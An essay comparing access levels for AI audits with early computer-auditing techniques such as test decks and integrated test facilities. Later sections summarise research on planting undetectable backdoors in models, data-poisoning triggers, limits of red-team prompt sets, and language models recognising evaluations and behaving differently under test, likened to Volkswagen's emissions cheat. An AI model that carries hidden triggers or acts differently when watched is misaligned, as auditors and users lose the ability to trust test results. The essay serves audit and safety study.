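# Black-box and white-box access for AI audits, compared with the techniques of early computer auditing

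## How auditors met the computer, and what access to an AI system means

In an audit, a qualified party gathers evidence by systematically examining an organisation's records, activities and claims, then gives an opinion that other people can rely on. The best-known kind is the financial audit, in which outside accountants check whether a company's published accounts give a fair picture of it. Companies began moving those accounts onto computers in the late 1950s, and the auditing of electronic data processing (EDP) systems developed as a branch of accountancy. In audits of artificial intelligence, which are much newer, researchers or specialist firms examine an AI system, and sometimes the company behind it, for dangerous abilities, discrimination, weak security and other risks.

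AI auditing and early computer auditing share a vocabulary of evidence and assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies, defines an audit in terms that an accountant of 1970 would have accepted. In both fields, the auditor has to judge a machine whose workings nobody can follow by eye. What the auditor can find out depends on method and on access, meaning what the company allows the auditor to see, run and ask. Access matters most to external auditors, who work for neither the developer nor the operator of the system, because internal auditors are employees and can usually see more.

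### Records without paper

An auditor of paper books could pick a sale, find the invoice, and follow the amount through the journal and the ledger to a total in the accounts. The auditor could also see the checks made along the way, such as a supervisor's signature or a second clerk's tally. Touche Ross' *Computer Controls and Audit* (1973), the manual of a large American accounting firm, describes how computers changed this. Data files often held much that companies did not routinely print, so an auditor who read only the print-outs saw part of the record. Rules inside programs authorised transactions in advance, replacing approvals that people had given by hand. Companies also stopped entering the same data separately in several departments, which saved labour, but the people who had handled the figures every day lost their feel for whether the figures looked right.

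A faulty rule in a program could cause errors on a large scale. *The Importance of EDP Audit and Control* (1977), a report in the newsletter EDP Analyzer, summarised findings by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. Federal computers issued more than 1.7 billion payment authorisations, cheques, bills and requisitions a year, worth some $44 billion, and no person reviewed them. One Veterans Administration system made monthly training payments to about 185,000 veterans. When a record arrived with data missing, the program filled in a standard value and paid anyway, and auditors put the resulting overpayments at around $700,000. Of 32 such cases of automated decision making, 30 involved criteria that were incomplete, inappropriate or wrong.

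The auditing profession took about a decade to equip itself for computers. The first textbooks on auditing with computers came out in the early 1960s. In 1967 the accounting firm Haskins & Sells introduced Auditape, a package of ready-made programs that let auditors who weren't programmers read and sample a client's magnetic tapes. The Institute of Internal Auditors published a manual on electronic data processing (EDP) the same year, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) followed with a book in 1968. In 1974, however, members of the Institute of Internal Auditors suspected that their colleagues were still not auditing computers adequately. The institute commissioned a study from the Stanford Research Institute, and IBM gave $500,000 for it. When the study appeared in 1977, EDP Analyzer reported that internal auditors still tended to check some outputs but not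 the controls in the programs.

### Around the computer and through it

Auditors used the term "auditing around the computer" for the habit of checking printed results by hand against the input documents without examining the processing. They could check a sample of transactions or compare balances.

According to the Touche Ross manual, the method cost little, needed little new training, focused on the results that a reader of the accounts would use, and was easy for everybody involved to understand. The manual also listed practical drawbacks. The method required detailed output from every stage of processing, which might not exist. A large system could produce more output than people could check by hand, even with statistical sampling, and representative data could be hard to get. Staff who worked only in this way also learned nothing about computers and were unprepared for more complex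 audits.

Two GAO auditors, Lainhart and Snyder, were harsher about auditing around the computer in *A Simultaneous-Parallel Approach To Testing Computerized Systems*, published in the summer 1977 issue of the agency's journal. They called it probably the cheapest, easiest and most widely used approach, but considered it the least effective because it ignored "the big black box". Matching inputs to outputs showed only that information had gone in and come back in a particular form. The auditor could not tell why the system had rejected a transaction, what had then happened to it, or where a missing record had been lost.

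Lainhart and Snyder had a method of their own to promote, and some of these complaints matter more for repairing a system than for giving an opinion on its accounts. An auditor can report that records are disappearing without knowing which program lost them. Their other argument, which is harder to answer, is that the people who enter transactions do not normally think up possible errors, so a sample of ordinary business may never trigger the checks meant to catch bad data. An auditor who watches only ordinary transactions therefore cannot know whether those checks work.

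The alternative was auditing through the computer, which meant testing the program's own processing and controls. Auditors could run made-up transactions through the client's program, either separately or alongside live ones. They could also reprocess real data with their own program or build audit code into the client's system.

Auditors could also read the program. Touche Ross called this program listing verification, or desk checking, and described it as the least used method. It demanded a high level of skill in the programming language, was slow and cumbersome for a large application, and had to work from a listing that any change to the program made obsolete. The listing also did not show what the operating system and utility programs did to the data. Software that drew flowcharts from the code made the logic easier to follow, but it was often expensive and still required an auditor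 who knew the application well. Touche Ross reserved code reading for debugging and specific problems.

So an auditor could hold the complete program and still prefer to test it from outside. Two of the manual's reasons carry over to AI with little change. Brundage and colleagues write that the same AI model can behave differently once a company changes the instructions, filters or tools around it, so a finding about one configuration may not hold for the one customers use. They call this configuration drift. An auditor who has inspected only the model is then in much the same position as one who has read last month's program listing, which may not match the program now in use.

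### What would have exposed Equity Funding

The Equity Funding Corporation of America collapsed in the spring of 1973, and the press presented the affair as a computer fraud. The company sold a package in which a customer bought, say, $1,000 of mutual fund shares, borrowed $400 against them, and used the loan to pay the first premium on a life insurance policy. Fortune's *Those daring young con men of Equity Funding* (2025) puts investors' losses at $300 million. The AICPA set up a committee to ask whether auditing standards should change as a result, and in particular whether customary procedures could reasonably have been expected to catch such a fraud.

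The AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) describes how the fraud worked. From about 1964, staff recorded nonexistent loans to customers and matching commission income. From 1969 they also invented insurance policies and sold the risk on them to other insurers, which paid cash equal to roughly 80 per cent of the first year's premium. In later years Equity Funding owed those insurers the renewal premiums on the invented policies, and it raised the money by inventing more. By the time of the bankruptcy, the false loans totalled about $62.3 million, and other false or inflated assets about $37.7 million.

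The computer played a small part in this fraud. In *How to audit a known fraud*, Grosman (1976), a member of Touche Ross, which took over as auditor after the collapse, called it an ordinary securities fraud. Until at least 1969 it consisted of one false accounting entry a month or a quarter, with no computer involved. The company later needed detailed records for the invented policies and kept some of them on the computer, but staff added the data off-line and used no unusual programming.

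This makes the case a fair test of what examining the computer system would have achieved. The programs would probably have processed an auditor's test transactions correctly, and a reader of the code would have found nothing strange, because the false entries were in the data. Auditing around the computer also had a weakness. According to the AICPA committee, the company apparently prepared documents to support the false entries only when auditors asked for them. An auditor who compared print-outs with these documents would have been checking false entries against papers made to match them.

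Other comparisons were more promising. When Grosman and his colleagues arrived, the books showed about $108 million of customer loans, but the detailed computer file added up to only $43 million, and the file turned out to contain all the real loans. The AICPA committee found that the two subsidiaries at the centre of the fraud had not even matched their false entries to each other, so an auditor who compared their books would have had reason to ask questions. Within the insurance file, the conspirators had marked the invented policies with special department numbers or billing codes. Former employees explained the codes, and the new auditors then wrote to every supposed policyholder to check. About two thirds of the insurance on the file did not exist.

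Grosman's team had advantages that the earlier auditors lacked. It knew there was a fraud, most of the senior managers had gone, and participants were talking. Still, all the useful evidence came from data files, related records, staff and outsiders, and none came from the program. Equity Funding's fraud had come to light because a disgruntled former employee talked to a securities analyst. In the Veterans Administration case, by contrast, the fault was in the program's logic, and a well-chosen test would have shown it. The access an auditor needs depends on where the fault is, which the auditor seldom knows beforehand.

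### Four kinds of access to an AI system

Writers on AI audits sort access by how far into the system it reaches. Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that developers adjust during training. To turn an input into an output, the network computes intermediate values called activations. Gradients measure how much a small change in the input or the weights would alter the result.

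*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" for everything that surrounds the model. With black-box access, an auditor designs inputs, sends them to the system and studies the outputs, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The auditor can run a set of test questions, try by hand to provoke harmful answers, or reuse attacks that worked on a different model. The auditor can also search automatically for inputs that cause failures, using methods that don't need gradients.

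Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. A common example is the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain that an evaluator who can see these probabilities can estimate directly how the model tends to perform, while a black-box evaluator has to sample many answers. They also note that companies have a reason to hesitate, because the probabilities can reveal details of the model's size and architecture, which are trade secrets.

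An auditor with white-box access has the model's weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Gradients make attacks more efficient because the auditor can use them to calculate which change to an input will push the model towards a forbidden output. The auditor can study activations to find the mechanisms behind a behaviour. Fine-tuning can bring out a harmful ability that the model does not normally display. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any of these analyses through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

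Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. An auditor can use it to trace a fault to a dataset or a development decision, and to focus tests on areas where the developer already found problems. An auditor can have full white-box access without any of this, and vice versa. The quality of the material varies a great deal. A model card, the short public summary that developers often release with a model, gives an auditor much less information than the full records of training and testing.

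An auditor's access depends largely on who employs them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that external researchers often have only black-box access, while internal teams may see the model and how the company trained it. Models with published weights are an exception, since anyone can examine them.

### The same words for different things

The four terms have caught on. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (October 2026) still uses three of them in much the same sense. The boundaries between them are less settled, as the table shows for some items an auditor might request. A dash means the paper does not classify the item.

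| What the auditor receives | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's written reasoning before its answer | – | black-box | grey-box |
| Output probabilities | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box |
| Fine-tuning | white-box | grey-box with the auditor's own data; white-box with a custom training objective | outside-the-box |
| A version without training to refuse harmful requests | – | black-box | outside-the-box |
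| Training data | outside-the-box | on a separate scale for information | outside-the-box |

Fine-tuning appears in three different places. Brundage and colleagues are also not quite consistent in their own terms. Their glossary counts training data as part of white-box access, but their table of access levels puts it outside the box. The lowest of their proposed levels of assurance combines "black-box" access with written reasoning and raw output scores, which the glossary calls grey-box. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines white-box access differently again, including the source code and the training procedure but typically not the training data.

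The terms are used most differently in work on investigations after something has gone wrong. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine a financial advice firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, the prompts and a record of each action the assistant took, but it cannot see the model's internals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this grey-box access, whereas under the definitions of Casper and colleagues the firm has black-box access to the model and a good deal of outside-the-box access. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, the white-box investigator is the model's provider, which has the training data as well as the weights.

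Scales of access differ partly because audits have different purposes. An investigator reconstructing last month's incident needs logs more than gradients, so it makes sense to build a scale for that work around logs. But readers learn little from the term "grey-box audit" unless the report also lists what the auditor received.

### What the EDP auditor already had

The terms "auditing around the computer" and "auditing through the computer" describe what the auditor chose to examine, while "black-box" and "white-box" describe what the auditor can reach, so the older pair does not match the newer one. In the 1970s, an auditor who ran made-up transactions through a client's payroll program was said to be auditing through the computer. An auditor who sends made-up questions to a language model today does similar work but is said to have black-box access.

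Auditing around the computer also differs from auditing through an API. It relied on the client's source documents and on real transactions the system had already processed. An external AI auditor with only an API has neither source documents nor a record of the system's ordinary use, but can choose any input, which an auditor working around the computer could not do.

The larger difference is how much auditors learned about a system before testing it. Touche Ross had its auditors begin an application review by reading the client's documentation, interviewing staff where necessary, and drawing their own flowcharts of the process. They might then watch the processing, ask about exceptions to the prescribed procedures, and walk a few transactions through the computer. They tested the controls after that. The auditors also reviewed the computer installation as a whole, because weak controls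 there could undermine the controls in every program that ran on it. In today's terms, an EDP auditor who never read a program listing still had extensive outside-the-box access.

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that third-party access to AI systems was often limited to a black-box API and remained at the developer's discretion. Evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training and deployment. The deepest arrangements they knew of with independent evaluators had included some non-public documents, versions of the model that would not refuse harmful requests, written assurances from the company on particular points, and one staff interview.

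The gap affects even the simplest test. To check a payroll program with a made-up employee, the auditor had to know what that employee should be paid, and could learn the rule from the client's documents and staff. The auditor could also learn from them which error checks the program was supposed to contain, and then try to trigger those checks. Someone testing an AI system through an API often has to decide without such help what a correct answer would be and which failures to look for.

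## Test data and behavioural test sets

Test data are made-up records, such as a fictitious employee in a payroll test. EDP auditors also called them a test deck, because clerks used to punch the transactions on cards. Davis (1968) explained the method in detail in the AICPA handbook *Auditing & EDP*. The auditor writes transactions for every valid and invalid condition worth testing, predicts what the program should do with each, runs them through the client's program and compares the results with those predictions.

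### A payroll test, step by step

Suppose a company pays its workers $5 an hour, with time and a half for anything above 40 hours a week. According to its documentation, the payroll program rejects any time card showing more than 80 hours. The auditor lists the controls described in the documentation and writes transactions to test each one, some ordinary and some with deliberate errors.

| Test transaction | Expected result |
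|---|---|
| 40 hours | Pay $200.00 |
| 45 hours | Pay $237.50 (40 hours at $5 and 5 hours at $7.50) |
| 95 hours | Reject: above the limit |
| 40 hours for an employee number not on file | Reject: no such employee |
| Letters in the field for hours | Reject: invalid data |

The auditor watches the client's operators run the deck, then checks the print-out against the list. If the program pays for the 95 hours, the limit is missing or does not work. A mismatch can also mean that the documentation is out of date or the auditor has made a mistake.

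Much of Davis's advice was about the arrangements around the test. A payroll program needs an employee file to work on, so the auditor had to get a copy of the client's file or build one. One company used 24 simulated records to stand for a file of 20,000 employees. The auditor also had to be sure the program being tested was the right one. Davis suggested asking the client's librarian for it without warning, or having the operators leave it in the computer after a normal run. Even then, the test showed only how the program worked on that day. To draw conclusions about the rest of the year, the auditor needed evidence of how the company controlled changes to its programs.

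The test deck could be small. A program handles all transactions of one type alike, so Davis thought one test of each type was enough. His example was a card that changed an employee's pay rate. The program checked five things about the card, which in theory made 32 combinations. But it stopped checking as soon as it found a new rate above $10, and other combinations made no difference either, so six tests were enough. To reduce the tests this way, an auditor had to know from the documentation what the program checked and in what order.

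Davis also described an audit at a manufacturer with 11,600 employees on its automated time-recording system. The auditors tested the time recording with 42 simulated transactions and the payroll with 196, many of them taken from the company's own tests. The cases included an employee hired and dismissed on the same day and one who asked for more holiday than they had left. One test exposed an unexpected fault. If the second-to-last employee in the file had an irregular transaction, the program skipped the last employee. The auditors' fictitious employees happened to be at the end of the file, and the second-to-last had an irregular transaction. Davis admitted that such tests would not necessarily find an error of this kind.

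### Rules nobody thought to test

Suppose the payroll program also contains a hidden rule that doubles the pay of one employee out of 10,000. A test deck that uses 50 employee numbers, picked at random, has a 0.5 per cent chance of including that employee. The auditor would need to test 9,500 numbers to raise the chance to 95 per cent. If the deck uses a separate file of 24 fictitious employees, the chance is zero. One test per type of transaction would still be enough in principle if the auditor treated the favoured employee as a separate type, but the auditor learns the types from the documentation, which does not mention this one.

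A fault that affects every account is easier to catch with test data. Mair (1971), in *New techniques in computer program verification*, told the story of a programmer at a savings institution who rounded every depositor's interest down to the penny and collected the fractions in his own account. Auditors who sampled real accounts missed it because they weren't looking for fractions of a penny and never happened to pick his account. A test deck would have been more likely to expose the fraud, because an auditor who had calculated the interest to the nearest penny would have found about half of the test accounts a penny short.

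Touche Ross recommended test data for debugging and for programs with a limited variety of transactions. For anything more complex, its manual cautioned that auditors could not foresee every condition, needed highly detailed documentation, and could spend a great deal of time on the work. They rarely knew the program's logic well, so some apparent program faults turned out to be faults in the test deck. The most serious objection was that the tests lacked objectivity because they followed the documented controls, whereas "what will go wrong is what is not expected".

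Mair, who helped to write the manual, had seen this happen at a commercial bank. A test deck confirmed that all the checks in the bank's instalment loan program worked as specified. A separate analysis of the loan file then found a number of accounts with negative balances, one of them for $30,000. Because negative balances are improbable on instalment loans, the program did not check for them, and the auditors, who had followed its design, did not test for them either. Mair was promoting another method, which relied on his firm's own audit software, but the negative balances are good evidence regardless of that method's merits.

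The remedy at the time was the test data generator, software that filled the fields of a transaction with random values, constants or values from a chosen range. It could also produce faulty data on purpose. Touche Ross thought generators saved time and helped with exceptions an auditor might not think of, although comprehensive packages could be expensive. Mair thought them better than designing tests by hand, but still considered it practically impossible to anticipate everything.

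Auditors who used generators also had to decide what the right results were. To check ten thousand random time cards, an auditor needed ten thousand correct pay figures, unless a simpler check would do, such as whether the program accepted any impossible hours. At the bank, random transactions might well have pushed a loan balance below zero, but somebody would still have had to notice that this was wrong.

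### Benchmarks and red-team prompts

The closest AI counterpart to a test deck is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Testers also use red-team prompts to try to provoke harmful output. These prompts resemble the deck's invalid transactions, and the expected result is usually a refusal. The automated searches for failures that Casper and colleagues count among the black-box methods are successors to test data generators.

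Some AI tests have expected results as definite as those of a payroll test. In an example from *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, the auditor adds a specified amount of noise to a set of images and checks whether a classifier still reaches the required accuracy. Coverage is a bigger problem. Touche Ross wanted a limited variety of transactions, but a general-purpose chatbot accepts anything a person can type.

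A sample of questions can miss gaps in even simple abilities. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) argues that a good average score can hide such gaps, and proposes reporting a "zero-error horizon", the problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. A model with half a billion weights could not be trusted with multiplication at all, while one with 72 billion made no mistakes up to 40. The measure suits arithmetic, where a tester can try every problem up to a given size and compute the answers, which is impossible for medical advice.

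EDP auditors welcomed overlap between their tests and the developer's material, but AI testers have to worry about it. Davis called the client's own test data the most expedient source of transactions, provided the auditor checked what it covered, and he noted that simulated records could in theory be used repeatedly. Unlike a payroll program, an AI model may learn from test material, because developers train models on huge collections of text that can include published test questions and their answers. A model with this problem, called contamination, can score well by recalling answers, and its score is then a poor guide to how it handles new questions.

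An auditor who has the training data can search it for the test questions. An auditor with only black-box access has to write new questions and keep them secret, which is difficult when the test requires sending them to the developer's servers. Developers can also tune a product to a known test without having seen the answers. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* cites a 1990s example, Pendragon's case against Sun Microsystems over a software benchmark, and notes that competition still pushes AI companies to seek the best scores on existing benchmarks. A system that can recognise a test may also behave differently during it.

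### Testing without the right answer

In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable programs", whose correct output is hard to determine. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, cites her article. Many uses of AI have the same problem. A report, for example, has no single correct summary, whereas an auditor testing a payroll program could work out the correct pay from the wage agreement.

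Testers can get round this by comparing outputs with each other. In a paired test, they send two inputs that differ in one attribute, such as loan applications that are identical except for names suggesting different ethnic origins. They do not need to know whether the applicant deserves the loan, only that the two decisions should match. A reliable estimate of unfairness can take many such queries, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites several attempts to reduce the number.

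Testers can check other relations between outputs in the same way. An applicant's chances should not fall when their income rises, and a factual answer should not change when the tester rewords the question. Someone who had never seen the overtime rule could have tested the payroll this way too, by checking that 46 hours paid no less than 45 and that two employees on the same rate got the same pay for the same hours.

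These tests can miss errors that affect both outputs equally. For example, a lender that refuses everybody passes the paired test. The tester also has to choose the relation, so Mair's complaint about preconceived situations applies here too. People may also disagree about which relation should hold.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* uses the dispute over COMPAS to show that auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data if nobody has settled the criterion. COMPAS is a tool used in American criminal justice to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group.

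It adds that safety is less well defined than fairness, and that much safety research assumes people know unsafe behaviour when they see it. An auditor who works this way decides what counts as a failure after seeing the output. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) handles this uncertainty by reporting failures under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful answers, the next adds any failure to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. A single failure rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports which definition was used.

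### How much a clean result proves

Davis needed only one test per type because a computer given the same program and data produced identical results. Mair relied on the same property, but held that auditors had to re-establish a program's reliability after every modification. Language models usually lack this property because they normally pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

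*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found safety failures in about 5.5 per cent of runs even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove chance. The estimated failure rates were close to zero when prompts were repeated only a few times, and they settled only after a moderate number of repetitions. The 5.5 per cent is an average, so it does not show how many prompts failed every time and how many only occasionally. Results also depend on how a prompt is worded, and *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* advises testers in safety-critical fields to try several phrasings and report the worst result.

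An auditor of such a system needs to know how high the failure rate could still be after a test finds no failures. If the model fails with the same probability p on every run, independently of the other runs, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible failure rate can be taken as the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

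After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would have less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. A rate of 0.3 per cent still means 3,000 failures in a million uses. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) credits the bounds to papers from 1934 and 1983, and the warning about very low failure rates to one from 1993.

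Public sets of red-team prompts are too small to reliably detect rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model which gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times would pass all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT 73 per cent of the time, and all 520 in AdvBench 59 per cent of the time. A tester would need almost 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and the largest of the eight sets reviewed has 2,100. For a failure rate of one in 100, 299 prompts are enough to do this, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many.

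The formula needs the number of independent trials, n, which not every published zero provides. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at one early document per developer that reported no or almost no successes on some test. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In the report on Google's Gemini model, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on difficulty. None of these counts is a number of independent trials. A "0%" with no counts is even less useful, since it may be rounded and gives no n to divide by. With one document per developer, the comparison cannot show how common these practices are.

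The way the runs are spread over prompts also matters. Suppose a tester runs ten prompts a hundred times each. If all 1,000 runs are clean, the tester has learned a good deal about those ten prompts, but a sample of ten is still compatible with failures on about a quarter of all possible prompts. Testers who choose each new question based on earlier answers, or who stop when they like the result, also need different mathematics. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) addresses this problem; "anytime-valid" means that a guarantee holds whenever the tester decides to stop.

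The bound applies only to uses that resemble the test. Suppose the test set leaves out a kind of request that makes up 1 per cent of real use, and the model fails on half of those requests. It will fail 5,000 times in a million uses, well above the 3,000 that the bound seemed to allow, and even a million more clean runs on the same kinds of question would not reveal the problem. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* predicts that real use will diverge from the test set in this way after release, as users adapt to a system and find new purposes for it. An attacker raises the failure rate further by deliberately looking for requests that make the model fail.

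### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The hidden payroll rule was a crude backdoor, which an auditor could have found by trying all 10,000 employee numbers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest developer can plant one that is much harder to find. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key turn a refusal into an approval by changing a few insignificant digits in the application. The bank tests the model on sample applications and finds nothing wrong.

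Their first method uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one. The dishonest company adds a check to the model that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check, and the model works normally. When the signature is valid, the backdoor sets the output.

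A tester would have to forge a digital signature to find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. The method works on any model, and the proof needs only the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The proof rules out every efficient test, meaning one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. The 3/n bound still holds for ordinary applications, because the model behaves well on them, but it offers no protection against someone who has the key.

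White-box access helps somewhat in this case. An auditor with the weights still cannot find an input that activates the backdoor, but might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise. Fine-tuning the model may not remove the backdoor, because they also proved that a developer can rebuild any neural network, at a similar size, so that further training by gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

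Their second method also defeats white-box inspection, but the proof covers only random Fourier feature networks and random ReLU networks, two simple kinds with a single hidden layer of random weights. The dishonest company uses the agreed training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Without the key, nobody can efficiently tell the tampered numbers from honest ones unless they can solve problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. Having the weights, architecture and training data therefore doesn't help an auditor detect the tampering.

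Large language models differ because their developers go on to adjust the initial random weights through long training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive this training. The construction also has a practical flaw, since anyone who compares one doctored input with the original can work out the key.

One remedy they discuss is to verify the training itself, including the source of the random numbers. An auditor would need evidence of how the developer made the model, which neither tests nor weights supply. They warn that proving the training was done correctly would take far more computing than the training alone, and would suit a client that buys only computing power better than one that also relies on the developer's expertise.

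Attackers who can only slip mislabelled examples into the training data have less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that when training installs a trigger rule this way, the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with white-box access and the same number of examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the argument. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn and did no better than chance when it was hard.

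Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a backdoor's trigger rule, not discovering that a model has a backdoor. The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and white-box access does not provide them. Kaneko notes that in practice these examples come from red-teaming or from analysing a past incident.

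## Test transactions in the live system

An auditor who runs a test deck learns how the program handles made-up transactions in a run arranged for the auditor. Lainhart and Snyder described several ways such a run differed from an ordinary one. The computer centre had to set aside machine time and staff, which was difficult at a site that worked around the clock. Where clerks typed transactions at terminals, programmers might have to alter the first programs in the chain to accept test input. The load was usually too light to reveal bottlenecks. The operators also knew whose run it was and would "take special care in processing the 'auditor's run'", so their usual mistakes might not appear.

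With an integrated test facility (ITF), auditors submitted their test transactions along with the day's real ones, and the same staff processed both. This removed the need for a separate run.

### The mini-company

Auditors also called the ITF a "mini-company", because it amounted to a small fictitious business inside the real one. According to Touche Ross, the fictitious entity could be as large as a division or as small as one employee. The Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, tried the ITF.

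The auditor of the $5-an-hour payroll could add a fictitious employee to the live file and submit a time card for 45 hours on the company's usual form. The file should then show pay of $237.50. A card for 95 hours the following week should appear on the list of rejected items. The auditor can follow both cards from one file to the next and see how long they take and whether either is lost. Touche Ross thought the method needed little technical training, since the auditor filled in ordinary forms, and cost little to run, since the test entries went through with the regular input. Above all, it tested the system as it was operating at the time.

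The company had to avoid paying the fictitious employee or counting the pay as an expense. The auditor could cancel the amounts with journal entries, which required no change to the program but relied on somebody making the right entries every time. Alternatively, programmers could change the program to leave the fictitious employee out of the totals. Systems that printed cheques or paid banks directly also needed what Lainhart and Snyder called "blockages" to stop the test payments.

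Touche Ross warned that test entries could destroy client files because they acted on live records. Running a test deck against a copy of the file avoided this risk. The manual also cautioned that the logic under test might differ from the logic that processed live data. If a program contains a special rule for the fictitious employee, the test no longer shows exactly how the program treats other employees.

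Lainhart and Snyder considered the ITF the most thorough method available and also the least used. The blockages and adjustments normally had to be part of the original design, because adding them to a working system meant almost a complete redesign. Auditors were seldom involved at the design stage.

### Splitting and merging

Their own method, the "simultaneous-parallel approach", kept the test entries in the daily traffic but away from the live files. Their example was a system in which district offices typed in transactions and received results and management reports.

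The auditor's test transactions came in through the same terminals as real ones, at the same time. A new program, SPLIT, picked out the test transactions by a combination of data fields that the auditor had chosen and put them in a separate file. The main update program ran first on the live transactions. A short check then let staff switch the test off if it threatened to delay important work. If the test was on, the update program ran again on the test transactions, with the same operating instructions except for the file names. A second new program, MERGE, joined the two sets of results, and the system sent them back to the district offices together. The management reports stayed separate so that no office saw totals that included fictitious business.

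Besides the two short programs, the method mainly required disk space. Lainhart and Snyder preferred disks to tapes because with tapes the operators would have had to mount extra reels for the test, which would have distorted the system's performance. The method lost some realism because live and test records went through the update in separate passes. The test results could be perfect even if an operator loaded the wrong tape for the live pass.

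The method required the auditor to make sure that test data was "not treated differently from live data", and to control program changes so that nobody could introduce one that affected only the test data. Lainhart and Snyder suggested using documentation software to trace the lines of code that acted on particular test items.

These conditions mattered because SPLIT could find the test transactions only if they carried an identifying mark. A dishonest programmer who knew the mark could write a rule that treated those transactions differently. The ITF had the same weakness, because the program had to recognise the fictitious entity to leave it out of the totals. An auditor with access to the code and the record of changes could look for such a rule, but an AI auditor with only API access cannot.

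### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen put a rule of this kind into its cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that about 482,000 Volkswagen and Audi diesel cars sold in the United States contained software that detected emissions tests. In a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The software recognized a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls in full during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

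Researchers at West Virginia University had come across the discrepancy by fitting portable measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. These road measurements were enough to show that the laboratory results were misleading, so the researchers did not need the software. Regulators then spent more than a year on further tests and questions before the company admitted the cause.

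An AI audit can go wrong in the same way. The developer can arrange for auditors to get different treatment, as Volkswagen did. The model may also behave differently under test because it has learned to recognize tests, even if nobody at the company intended this.

### Models that recognise a test

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test. The samples came from 61 datasets, some from public benchmarks and others from real conversations and the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Both models and people found agent tasks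 easier to classify than chats. The models were also far better than chance at identifying what a test was for.

The researchers in that experiment asked the question, while Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of the distinction when nobody asks. They took 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). In each pair, one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. From the average difference in activations, they built a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internals. They used it to separate real conversations from benchmark questions in six models with 7 to 49 billion weights. At the best layer of each model, the probe scored above 0.7 on the same scale.

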